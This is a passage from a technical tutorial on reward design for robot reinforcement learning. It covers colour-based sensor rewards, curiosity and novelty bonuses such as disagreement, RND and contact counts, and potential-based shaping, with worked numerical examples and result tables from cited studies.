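The change reward adds to the return when the sensor reading moves in the right direction and applies a penalty when it moves the other way. Hertweck and colleagues also trained an arm without the penalty, and it quickly learned to move its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block.

Suppose the policy's job is to raise the reading. The gripper covers part of the coloured area, which lowers the reading from 40 to 10 on a 100-point scale, and then moves away, which raises it to 40 again:

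| | Covering, 40 to 10 | Uncovering, 10 to 40 | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| With the penalty | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Pushing the block until the reading goes from 40 to 100 earns 0.6, after which further pushing earns nothing. Each gripper cycle earns 0.3. If a cycle takes one second, a policy in control for 200 steps can complete ten cycles and earn 3.0, five times the reward for the push.

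With the penalty, discounting changes the totals slightly because a later loss counts for less. An arm that starts at 10, raises the reading to 40 and lowers it again ten steps later earns 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.03. If it repeats this cycle forever, the discounted total is about 0.16. Raising the reading once and leaving it there earns 0.3, so cycling is still worse.

The penalty does not help when the arm can cover pixels once and leave its gripper there. Hertweck and colleagues saw this when too much of the background had the block's colour. Suppose 100 pixels of the mask belong to the block and 900 to a fixed patch of background, and z is the average position of all 1,000. Pushing the block 20 columns to the right moves z by only 2 columns. Covering 200 background pixels whose average position is 20 columns to the left of z moves z by 200 × 20 / 800 = 5 columns, so the arm gets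 more than twice the reward without touching the block.

When the block is the only object of its colour, pushing it 20 columns moves the average by the full 20, while covering its left half moves it by only a quarter of the block's width. Pushing is then usually the better strategy, although the formula is the same.

These exploits waste training time, and can waste all of it, because an arm that keeps covering pixels collects little data about the block. They do not make a failed lift count as a success, since the lifting policy still trains on the task reward.

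Hertweck and colleagues left filtering out the background to future work. *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) instead filters out the robot, using a model trained on 200 images to recognise the arm. It then blurs the images to suppress shadows and counts the pixels that have changed since the start of the attempt. The reward depends on this count, so no one has to choose a colour. Comparing each image with the first one worked better than comparing it with the previous one, probably because the changes between consecutive frames are too small to detect reliably.

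Mendonca and colleagues let a real arm explore two toy kitchens for 100 to 150 short attempts per object. The arm then used its recorded attempts to reach a goal shown in a picture, such as an open cabinet. The table shows success rates over ten trials. LEXA is a curiosity method that seeks images its model cannot yet predict.

| Exploration signal | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
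| Curiosity about the whole image (LEXA) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amount of change | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Amount of change, plus curiosity about changes (ALAN) | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The arm filled much of the image, so LEXA spent many of its attempts learning to predict the arm. The reward for change did much better on three of the four tasks, but picking up the knife also required curiosity. For every method, an object detector found the objects, a person chose which one to explore, and each attempt started with the gripper close to that object. People also put the knife or pan back when it fell.

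### What the designer still chooses

A person still has to choose the colour range, the camera views and the sensors. Hertweck and colleagues varied each of these.

The colour range does not have to match only one object. The arm learned to lift when the basket held two blocks of the same colour, and also when a fixed, not too large part of the basket had the block's colour. A designer who doesn't know the colour in advance can add up the rewards for many colour ranges. In simulation, this worked even when the block had a different colour in every episode. On the real arm, the researchers replaced the object several times during training with objects of other colours and shapes. Performance dropped after each replacement and then recovered, so the reward transferred to new objects more easily than the policy did. The arm also lifted a soft, multicoloured baby toy.

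The camera's position mattered less. The arm learned to lift with each of three viewpoints for the reward, though at different speeds. Unlike a distance reward, the colour reading doesn't need a new calibration for each viewpoint, because "further right in the image" remains a usable direction from almost any angle. The object still has to be in the camera's view, which is why the Ball-in-a-Cup experiment needed a net and limits on the joints.

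To test the choice of sensors, Hertweck and colleagues used nearly all of them. They gave the arm set-point rewards for the touch sensor, every joint of the arm and gripper, and the two colour readings, which made 22 auxiliary policies. With the learned scheduler, the arm learned to lift. A designer can therefore include sensors without knowing which will help, but each one takes up some of the robot's time.

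In *Representation Matters*, Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020) measured how the number of auxiliary policies affects learning speed and tested whether a neural network could choose the readings. They trained several networks to compress camera images into a few numbers, and created one policy to minimise and one to maximise each number. On simulated lifting, stacking and pushing, learning was faster with 4 auxiliary policies than with 32, even though every policy trained on all the data. The learned scheduler's advantage over choosing policies at random also grew with the number of policies.

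The kind of number also mattered. Networks that separated the scene into objects, or tracked points on moving objects, produced useful auxiliary tasks, as did the colour readings, at least in the smaller set. A network that mixed several properties of the scene into each number did poorly, probably because the arm cannot easily control such a number. The arm could learn to stack even when none of the readings described the lower block, so they did not have to cover everything relevant to the task.

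These networks still required task knowledge. Wulfmeier and colleagues pretrained them on images from an agent that had already trained on stacking, and selected the most relevant numbers by hand for the smaller sets. They call the dependence on existing data one of the biggest shortcomings of their work. A robot that starts from scratch has no such data, but it can use a colour filter from the first frame.

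Later work has not settled on a best scheduler. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) keeps the SAC-X structure but defines each task by examples of finished states instead of a formula. It selects policies at random with fixed weights, citing earlier work where this outperformed a more complex learned scheduler. With few auxiliary tasks, an engineer could reasonably start with random selection.

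*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains auxiliary policies to reach a state where a chosen feature is high, while still counting the main task's rewards along the way. For example, a policy for raising the block in the image would avoid a route on which the main task penalises a collision. A simple sensor intention has no such restraint unless the designer adds one, as Hertweck and colleagues did on the real arm by ending an episode with zero reward when the force at the wrist stayed above 20 newtons.

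In recent projects, researchers still have to decide which readings matter. *Baby Sophia* (2025) pools 17,175 touch values from across a body into one signal per body region and rewards the learner for discovering new regions. Like the colour mask, this reduces many raw values to a few that a policy can control. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) gives touch extra weight in a curiosity reward because the other sensors would otherwise outweigh it.

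*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to choose practice tasks. Some agents look at the objects in a simulated scene and propose tasks that are new but not too difficult. Others write programs to carry out the tasks, check the results and save successful programs for later use. The designer no longer has to choose a colour range or a set of sensors. But the agents could wrongly judge a faulty program successful and save it, whereas a colour reading involves no judgement of success.

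## Rewarding surprise, novelty and new contacts

Simple sensor intentions use fixed reward formulas, while curiosity rewards shrink as an outcome becomes familiar. The arm therefore has to find new outcomes to keep earning reward. The designer has to choose how the program measures familiarity instead of choosing set points or colour ranges.

### Counts, errors and disagreement

The most direct measure of novelty is a count of the robot's visits to each state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two common formulas for the reward, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Under 1/√n, the fourth visit earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts are useless for camera images because two images are almost never identical, so nearly every image would count as a first visit. The program therefore has to group similar states or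 estimate a count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses one such estimate, the *pseudo-count*, which depends on how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after that observation occurs once more.

Prediction-error curiosity rewards the robot for outcomes that a network f predicts badly:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here x is the observation, a is the action and φ is an encoding that compresses the observation into fewer numbers. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents the game scores. Predicting raw images worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. When a fixed network with random weights produced the encoding, the agents outscored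 random play in 70% of the Atari games.

The figure was 75% with an encoding from a network trained to infer the action from the images before and after it. This second encoding keeps what the robot's actions affect and may lose the rest, so an arm that has not yet touched the block would have little data for learning to encode the block.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several prediction models instead of one. The models start from different weights and learn from different random samples of the same data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

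$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_i(x_t,a_t) - \bar f(x_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

Here k is the number of models, five in the experiments, and f̄ is their average prediction. If the five models predict that a push will move the block by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm, the reward is 8. Once the models have been trained on enough pushes for their predictions to agree, the reward is close to 0. The reward therefore favors actions for which the models have too little data to make similar predictions.

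*Random network distillation*, or RND, does not predict the results of actions at all. It passes each observation through a network g with fixed random weights, and trains a second network ĝ to produce the same output:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat g(x_{t+1}) - g(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

ĝ copies the output of g well only for observations similar to those in its training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation, even though the output of g has no meaning in itself. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained with this error as the only reward consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores.

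### Input that never becomes predictable

In the *noisy-TV problem*, an arm rewarded for prediction error can press a button that makes a television show a random picture. No model can predict the next picture, so the error stays high and the arm can earn reward indefinitely by pressing the button.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that an agent rewarded for surprise prefers to keep a random display running even when it already knows the probabilities, so a better model does not remove this preference. If a robot arm presses a button that switches a television to one of four equally likely pictures, each press gives two bits of surprise, however often the arm has pressed the button before.

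Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added. Adding a television and an action that changed its channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned the task eventually.

The action-based encoding helps when the television changes on its own, because the agent's actions do not affect the picture. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it fails when the agent can change the picture with a remote control.

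A robot can have this problem without a television, because its grip may slip or its sensors may be noisy. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a bunch of keys, whose movements are so hard to predict, though not random, that a robot arm could keep handling them and ignore everything else.

Prediction error combines *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and does not. Disagreement between models mostly measures epistemic uncertainty. If a push moves the block by a random distance between 0 and 12 cm, all five models eventually predict the average, 6 cm. These predictions are usually wrong, but they match, so the reward disappears. In a copy of the maze experiment, Pathak and colleagues found that disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there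 was no television and better when there was one.

Models' predictions can also converge before they are accurate. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a set of models that predict a robot's motion and found that their disagreement was smaller than their error both one step and 100 steps ahead. The disagreement still helped identify which predictions were worse, which may be enough to choose between places to explore. But an arm could stop exploring an object while all its models are wrong about it in the same way.

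RND avoids the problem of random outcomes in a different way, because g always gives the same output for the same image. However, each random image is also new, so ĝ may keep making errors. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) therefore runs two versions of RND in a grid world where half the cells show random pixels. One receives the agent's location, which becomes familiar, and the other receives the pixels, which do not repeat.

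### Rewarding improvement in the model

Another solution is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) traces this idea, called *learning progress*, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A random picture produces no reward on average, because seeing it does not improve the next prediction.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a version for image observations. They update the prediction model at regular intervals. A second network learns to estimate the error that the previous version of the model would have made after a given observation and action. The reward is

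$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

where ε is the logarithm of the mean squared error. If an update halves the error, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002. The robot can therefore earn as much by refining an already accurate prediction as by correcting a poor one.

The earlier error could come from a saved copy of the old model instead of a second network, but Hou and colleagues prove that comparing against a single older model can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something.

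One of their tests compared the method with others in a simulated 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, averaging over ten runs. Their agent visited 1,347.6 states on average across three versions of the maze, 7.6% more than the next best method. The advantage came from the two noisy versions, one with a wall of random pixels and one that replaced the camera image with a random photograph when the agent stood still. In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better.

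Another test used MountainCar, a simple simulated car with continuous controls. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and produced random observations. The table shows the share of the car's possible states that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
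| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error, action-based encoding | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, but disagreement explored more when there was no noise. With noise, the six-point difference between them is small compared with the standard deviation across runs, which was 14.6 points for learning progress. The collapse of the prediction-error reward is much clearer. It also matches the older finding about the remote control, because here too the agent's own action produced the noise.

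On Atari games, learning progress scored highest in four of six comparisons. Hou and colleagues did not test a robot arm, where most of the unpredictable events that matter begin with contact.

### Curiosity on a robot arm

Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement on a real arm at a table with three objects and no task reward. For each attempt, the policy chose a point on the table, an angle and whether to push or grasp. After 700 attempts, about 67% of the arm's actions touched an object in tests with objects it had never seen. Random actions touched one 17% of the time, and a policy trained on prediction error did so only 1% of the time.

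The gap between the two curiosity methods may come partly from the way each policy learned. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so the program can calculate how a change in the action would change the reward and adjust the policy directly. Because prediction error also depends on what happens after the action, the other policy had to learn by trial and error, with an algorithm that needs much more data. Pathak and colleagues think this policy collapsed. The choice of actions also helped every method, because each attempt took the gripper to the table's surface.

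An arm that controls its own motion at every step can earn curiosity rewards without touching anything. It can move through unfamiliar positions in the air, where its models' predictions of the resulting images will differ from one another. Some researchers therefore base the curiosity reward on touch. Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, train a network to predict an interaction's touch sensor readings from an image, and reward the arm when the actual readings differ from the prediction. In simulation, the arm learned to push objects and open doors from this reward and a sparse task reward.

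A reward of this kind is still a prediction error, so noisy touch readings can keep it high. The method in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, called TACEX, uses disagreement instead and calculates it separately for each sense. Its bonus is

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \lambda\left(\omega_v \lVert\sigma_v\rVert + \omega_\iota \lVert\sigma_\iota\rVert + \omega_z \lVert\sigma_z\rVert\right)$$

where σ_v, σ_ι and σ_z are the disagreements about the encoded image, the encoded touch reading and a description of the robot's state that combines several inputs. The weights ω set how much each counts, and λ sets the size of the whole bonus.

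Suppose the disagreement is 1.0 for vision and 0.1 for touch. If the program combines them into one vector and uses its length as the reward, the reward is √(1.0² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Removing the touch term would lower it by only 0.5%. If only touch has a weight above zero, it supplies the entire reward. The arm then has to touch an object to earn much, because touch readings in empty space soon become easy to predict.

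The researchers isolated the effect of the bonus by letting a simulated gripper explore one object with no task reward. They ran each combination of weights with five random seeds. The gripper rarely interacted with the object without the touch term. With it, the gripper spent more time grasping than even a policy trained directly on a sparse pick-and-place reward. The researchers then added the pick-and-place reward to each step of the recorded data and trained a new policy on that data alone. The data from touch-driven exploration gave the best results.

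With four objects, the choice of weights affected what the gripper explored. The researchers calculated an effective number of objects from each object's share p of the grasps:

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

N is 2 when attention is split equally between two objects and about 1.4 when the split is 90–10. It was close to 1 with touch alone and about 2 with vision added. Touch alone did slightly better at pick-and-place, which involved only one object. A designer who does not know which object the later task will need may prefer to include vision.

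The researchers also used the bonus to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on eight simulated tasks. They kept the model fixed and trained a small network to choose the noise from which the model generates its movements. The bonus helped on some tasks, but it could distract the model when it already explored well. In a comparison on five tasks, a bonus for touch and vision together gave the highest average success on every task, although bonuses without touch came close on several. All the TACEX experiments were simulated, so they don't show how sensor noise, drift or wear would affect the reward on a real arm.

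Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, also calculate curiosity separately for each sense. They trained a simulated robot to follow commands such as "push red cube", using 60 commands for training and 120 others for testing. After 60,000 rounds of training, the robot succeeded at 85.1% of the new commands with curiosity about every sense and 41% without curiosity. The robot without curiosity reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so in this experiment curiosity mainly sped up learning.

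### Counting which finger touches what

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, return to visit counts, but count contacts instead of states. They divide the object's surface into regions, usually 32, and record how often each finger of a robot hand has touched each one. At every step, the program calculates a novelty score:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \frac{c_{t,f}}{\sqrt{n_{t,f}+1}}$$

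Here F is the number of fingers, c is 1 if finger f is touching the object and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of earlier contacts between that finger and that region. The hand earns a reward only if the score beats its best so far in the episode:

$$r_t = \alpha \max(0,\; S_t - S_{\max})$$

For a four-fingered hand, the first touch on a new region gives a score of 0.25. Letting go and touching the region again earns no further reward in that episode. Putting a second finger on another new region at the same time raises the score to 0.5 and earns a further 0.25α.

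Since S never exceeds 1, the contact rewards in an episode total at most α. In most experiments α was 200, while the success bonus in the retrieval tasks was 4,000. Collecting contacts therefore cannot yield more reward than completing one of these tasks.

A second reward provides guidance before contact by rising as a finger approaches regions it has rarely touched. It also counts only improvements on the episode's best score. Its influence falls with distance, to 37% at 3 cm and 5% at 9 cm.

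The program counts contacts separately for different situations. A network compresses the object's current and goal positions into a short code, and each code has its own table of contact counts. In a test where a box started in one of two positions that required pushes in opposite directions, the hand succeeded in 100% of attempts with separate tables and 18% with a single table. With a single table, contacts the hand had already made in one situation earned little reward in the other, where it still needed them.

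### Seven tasks and a real hand

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the task reward alone and with three other exploration rewards. One counts visits to groups of states, another is Rajeswar and colleagues' reward for touch surprise, and the last applies RND to the distance between hand and object. The table shows success rates after full training, averaged over five seeds.

| Simulated task | Task reward alone | Best of the three other rewards | ContactExplorer |
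|---|---|---|---|
| Pull one object from a packed row | 77% | 91% | 96% |
| Lift a cube from a narrow container | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Turn an object in the hand | 78% | 79% | 86% |
| Open an object with two hands | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Lift a board with two hands | 36% | 38% | 80% |
| Grasp and move an object | 68% | 72% | 79% |
| Take a cube from a tightly filled bin | 53% | 62% | 77% |

ContactExplorer averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the task reward alone and 54–56% for the other methods. Much of this gain comes from the container and board tasks; on the other five, the average rose from about 74% to 87%. Liu and colleagues suggest that touch surprise did poorly because forces change abruptly when fingers make and break contact, and that RND rewarded new distances whether or not the hand touched anything.

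For most of the tasks, the "task reward alone" includes shaping terms for bringing the hand closer to the object and the object closer to its goal, so it is not a sparse reward. The object-to-goal term counts only when hand-written contact conditions are met. In the container task, for example, the cube may touch the floor and one particular wall but none of the other three. The experiments therefore show that a contact bonus can improve a shaping reward, but they do not show how well it would work with only a signal for success.

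Liu and colleagues show that the bonus can replace one kind of task knowledge, which is where to start the hand. When they started it close to the cube's surface, in a position chosen for the container task, the task reward alone reached 33%. ContactExplorer reached 88% from the ordinary starting position, but only 36% with either of its two rewards alone.

To transfer the packed-row task to a real arm and hand, the researchers first trained a policy in simulation. They then trained a second policy to imitate 1,000 of the first policy's successful attempts using only joint angles and data from two depth cameras. In 30 real trials, the second policy exposed the target object 23 times and carried it to the goal 10 times. A policy prepared the same way but without the contact bonus exposed the object 11 times and carried it to the goal once. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the hand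 did not catch and steady the object after freeing it.

The contact reward was computed only during training, in a simulator that supplied the object's exact position, points on its surface and the contact forces. Computing it on a real hand would require a 3D model of the object, continuous tracking and a touch reading from each finger. That is more state estimation than a reward based on the distance between gripper and block requires, even though the contact reward is for novelty and contains no information about the goal. An intrinsic reward avoids state estimation only if the program can compute it from the robot's own sensors.

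### Errors in what counts as new

A novelty reward can fail because the program groups situations badly. In the container task, Liu and colleagues found that pushing the network's codes more strongly towards 0 or 1 during training lowered the success rate from 90% to 52% at one code length. Even with good groups, a novelty reward causes trouble if a task requires repetition. To unscrew a lid, for example, the hand may have to make the same contact many times, and each repetition earns a smaller reward than the last.

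The size of the bonus matters as much. Liu and colleagues scaled both of their rewards up and down together in the container task:

| Size of the bonus | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 17% |
| One half | 52% |
| Default | 88% |
| Double | 89% |
| Four times | 56% |

A designer cannot easily work out the right size for a novelty reward in advance, and if the reward comes from a learned model, the right size also changes as the model improves. Burda and colleagues divide the random network distillation (RND) reward by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies, which keeps the reward on a similar scale throughout training. This makes rewards comparable between environments, but the designer still has to choose how heavily to weight novelty relative to the task.

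A curiosity reward can also change how a robot moves. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated arms for prediction error, and the arms made large, jerky movements. A large movement changes the image more, so it usually produces a larger prediction error even if the robot learns little from it. When the researchers trained another network to estimate the usual error for each situation and action, and rewarded only errors above that level, the movements became smoother.

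The researchers judged the method by how well the robot's vision network reconstructed new images. Compared with a reward based only on how hard each image was to reconstruct, adding the raw prediction error lowered the reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected version lowered it by 14.5%. In scenes with objects, the corrected version also led the arm to move objects 18.2% more often, counting only moves of more than 5 cm. They did not test whether the arm could then learn a task faster.

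On a real robot, unfamiliar events can be dangerous. In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND reward often spiked when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. A real arm could similarly earn a large reward for a violent collision, because collisions are rare and hard to predict. Giving touch more weight would not prevent this, and TACEX has no limit on contact force. According to *PlayPolicy* (2026), curiosity does not steer a robot towards safe contact with objects. Its method learns from human play instead.

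An engineer can end the episode when the force at the wrist gets too high, as Hertweck and colleagues did, so that the arm loses any reward it could still have earned. But Burda and colleagues found that RND explored more when the intrinsic return continued past the end of an episode. With that setting, the arm loses much less future reward when a collision ends the episode, so a force limit would be less effective at training it to avoid collisions.

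## Adding an extra signal without changing the task

After choosing a shaping reward or an auxiliary objective, an engineer has to decide how to connect it to the policy that does the task. There are four common ways:

1. Add the signal to the task reward and train one policy on the sum.
2. Add it at first, then reduce its weight to zero during training.
3. Train separate policies on it and use them only to collect data for the task policy.
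4. Turn it into a training loss for network layers that the task policy also uses, without changing the reward.

| Connection | What the task policy maximises | What an error in the signal can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the task reward | The sum | The final behaviour |
| Added, then faded out | The task reward alone, by the end | Exploration time, and the final behaviour if too little training remains after the fade |
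| Separate policies | The task reward alone | Robot time and the usefulness of the data |
| Loss on shared layers | The task reward alone | Network capacity, and so the speed and quality of learning |

Fading out the extra signal can fail when the policy still needs it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested fading on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent received game points plus the RND novelty bonus, and the weight of the bonus fell steadily to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero. The score never recovered, even though the agent trained on game points alone for the whole second half.

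Training a separate policy on the extra signal keeps that signal out of the task policy's reward, so an exploit such as covering coloured pixels wastes time and data but does not change the task. In SAC-X (Riedmiller et al.), the policies share network layers, so a bad auxiliary reward can also take up network capacity.

The best-known early example of the fourth connection is UNREAL, introduced by Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). They gave a game-playing agent extra outputs that learned to change small patches of the image as much as possible, and another that predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. These outputs never controlled the agent, but training them also trained the layers that processed its images. On a set of 3D maze tasks, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average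 than the same agent without the extra losses.

An auxiliary loss on shared layers helps a network make better use of the data it has, but the task policy still chooses every action, so the loss helps little if the arm has never touched the block. Separate auxiliary policies also choose actions, which changes the data the network gets. This fits the SAC-X stacking experiments, where the arm learned much faster once the auxiliary policies also controlled it.

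Adding the signal to the task reward is the simplest option, since it needs only one policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, notes that most of the successful work in robot learning has added shaping rewards directly, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding them that does provide this guarantee.

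### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed back. The arm that repeatedly hid and revealed its block exploited the same kind of flaw in its reward.

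A small example shows why circling was the better strategy. Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it. Going straight to the goal then earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times (1 + 1) = 3.52$$

A robot that steps forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step:

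$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy is therefore never to arrive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that rules this out. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and rewards the discounted change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and stepping back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7.

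| Policy | Task reward alone | With 1 per step forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |
| Advantage of going to the goal | 0.81 | −1.74 | 0.81 |

The potential raises both returns by 3, so the advantage of reaching the goal is the same as without shaping. Looping still earns a shaping reward, but no more than standing still, which earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step and 3 in total.

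### Why the ranking cannot change

Add up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel, and only the first and last potentials remain. If the task continues forever and the potential is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. If the episode ends at a goal whose potential is 0, the last term is zero immediately. In both cases the return G becomes

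$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The robot cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it starts in s₀ whatever it does next. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument works from any state and after any first action, so

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Subtracting Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in a state equally, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the values shift this way under any policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with shaping therefore also falls 0.1 short without it.

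Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about how actions change the state, any shaping reward that depends only on individual transitions and doesn't have this form will change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the environment. A different formula may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, but the designer has to check that case separately.

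### What a potential does for learning

The guarantee covers the best policy but not how quickly a robot finds it. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function. Every state would then have a shaped value of 0 under optimal behaviour, and the robot could recognise the best action from its immediate reward. A designer who knew that function would not need to train anything, but an estimate of it can help. In a grid world where each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, which is roughly minus the expected number of steps.

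*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for a learner that stores Q in a table, adding such a shaping reward has the same effect as starting each entry at Φ(s) and leaving the reward unchanged. The equivalence requires that the learner choose actions using only the differences between their Q-values. The potential is thus a first guess about which states are good, which the learner corrects with experience. A large network has no table entries to fill in beforehand, so shaping is often the easier way to supply this guess.

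A potential also removes the incentive that made Popov and colleagues' arm hold on to its brick. Suppose Φ is 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward is then 0.2475 for grasping, −0.0025 for each step of holding, and −0.25 for letting go. After discounting, repeatedly picking up and dropping the brick adds up to zero. Once the arm is holding the brick, the remaining shaping rewards total −0.25 whether it lets go now or keeps holding, as long as the potential returns to 0 at the end of the episode. Releasing the brick is therefore better whenever it has any chance of producing a stack. When the arm instead received 0.25 for each step of holding, that chance had to exceed one in three with 20 steps left.

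Errors in position estimates also do less harm in a potential-based reward than in a plain distance reward. If the camera always places the block 2 cm too far left, a potential computed from that estimate steers the gripper slightly to the left at first. But its total contribution is −Φ(s₀) whatever the arm does, so the best policy is still to lift the block. Random noise also cancels if the program computes each estimate once and uses it both when the arm enters a state and when it leaves.

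### Where the guarantee stops

Many robot episodes end because time runs out, and the potential of the last state then remains in the shaped return. Suppose an episode lasts two steps. The robot can stay three steps from the goal and immediately earn 0.5 for some other part of the task, or move two steps closer and earn nothing. Staying earns more task reward, but with the potential from the earlier example, the shaped return is 0.5 + 3 − 0.81 × 3 = 1.07 for staying and 3 − 0.81 × 1 = 2.19 for moving. The usual remedy, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits to Grześ (2017), is to count the potential as 0 at the final step. The shaped returns are then 3.5 for staying and 3 for moving, which restores the original ranking.

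This remedy is unnecessary for algorithms that treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the return that would have followed. An accurate estimate for the last state already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term.

A potential that changes during training is safe if each step's minus term uses the same potential value as the previous step's plus term. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) summarises this result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who used the potential in force on arrival for the plus term. A replay buffer makes it easy to get this wrong. Suppose the robot stood still at distance 3 when the potential was −3, and the designer later doubles every potential. The stored reward was 0.3, and updating both terms would make it 0.6. A program that updates only the arrival term computes 0.9 × (−6) + 3 =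 −2.4, and the terms no longer cancel.

Bahrpeyma points out that recalculating both terms with the current potential restores the correct form, but the learner's rewards then change whenever the potential does. The proof does not show that a neural network will cope with this. Bahrpeyma also warns against assuming that the guarantee holds when the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or replay data.

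Even a fixed potential can make learning harder. Adding 3 to every potential in the example except the goal's, which has to stay at 0, gives the start a potential of 0 and the state next to the goal a potential of 2. Going to the goal returns 0.81 and looping returns 0, so the ranking is correct. However, the final step earns 1 for the goal and −2 from shaping, for a total of −1. A robot that has not yet learned how good the earlier steps are may learn to avoid that step. Bahrpeyma cites deep-learning experiments in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it doesn't affect the ranking.

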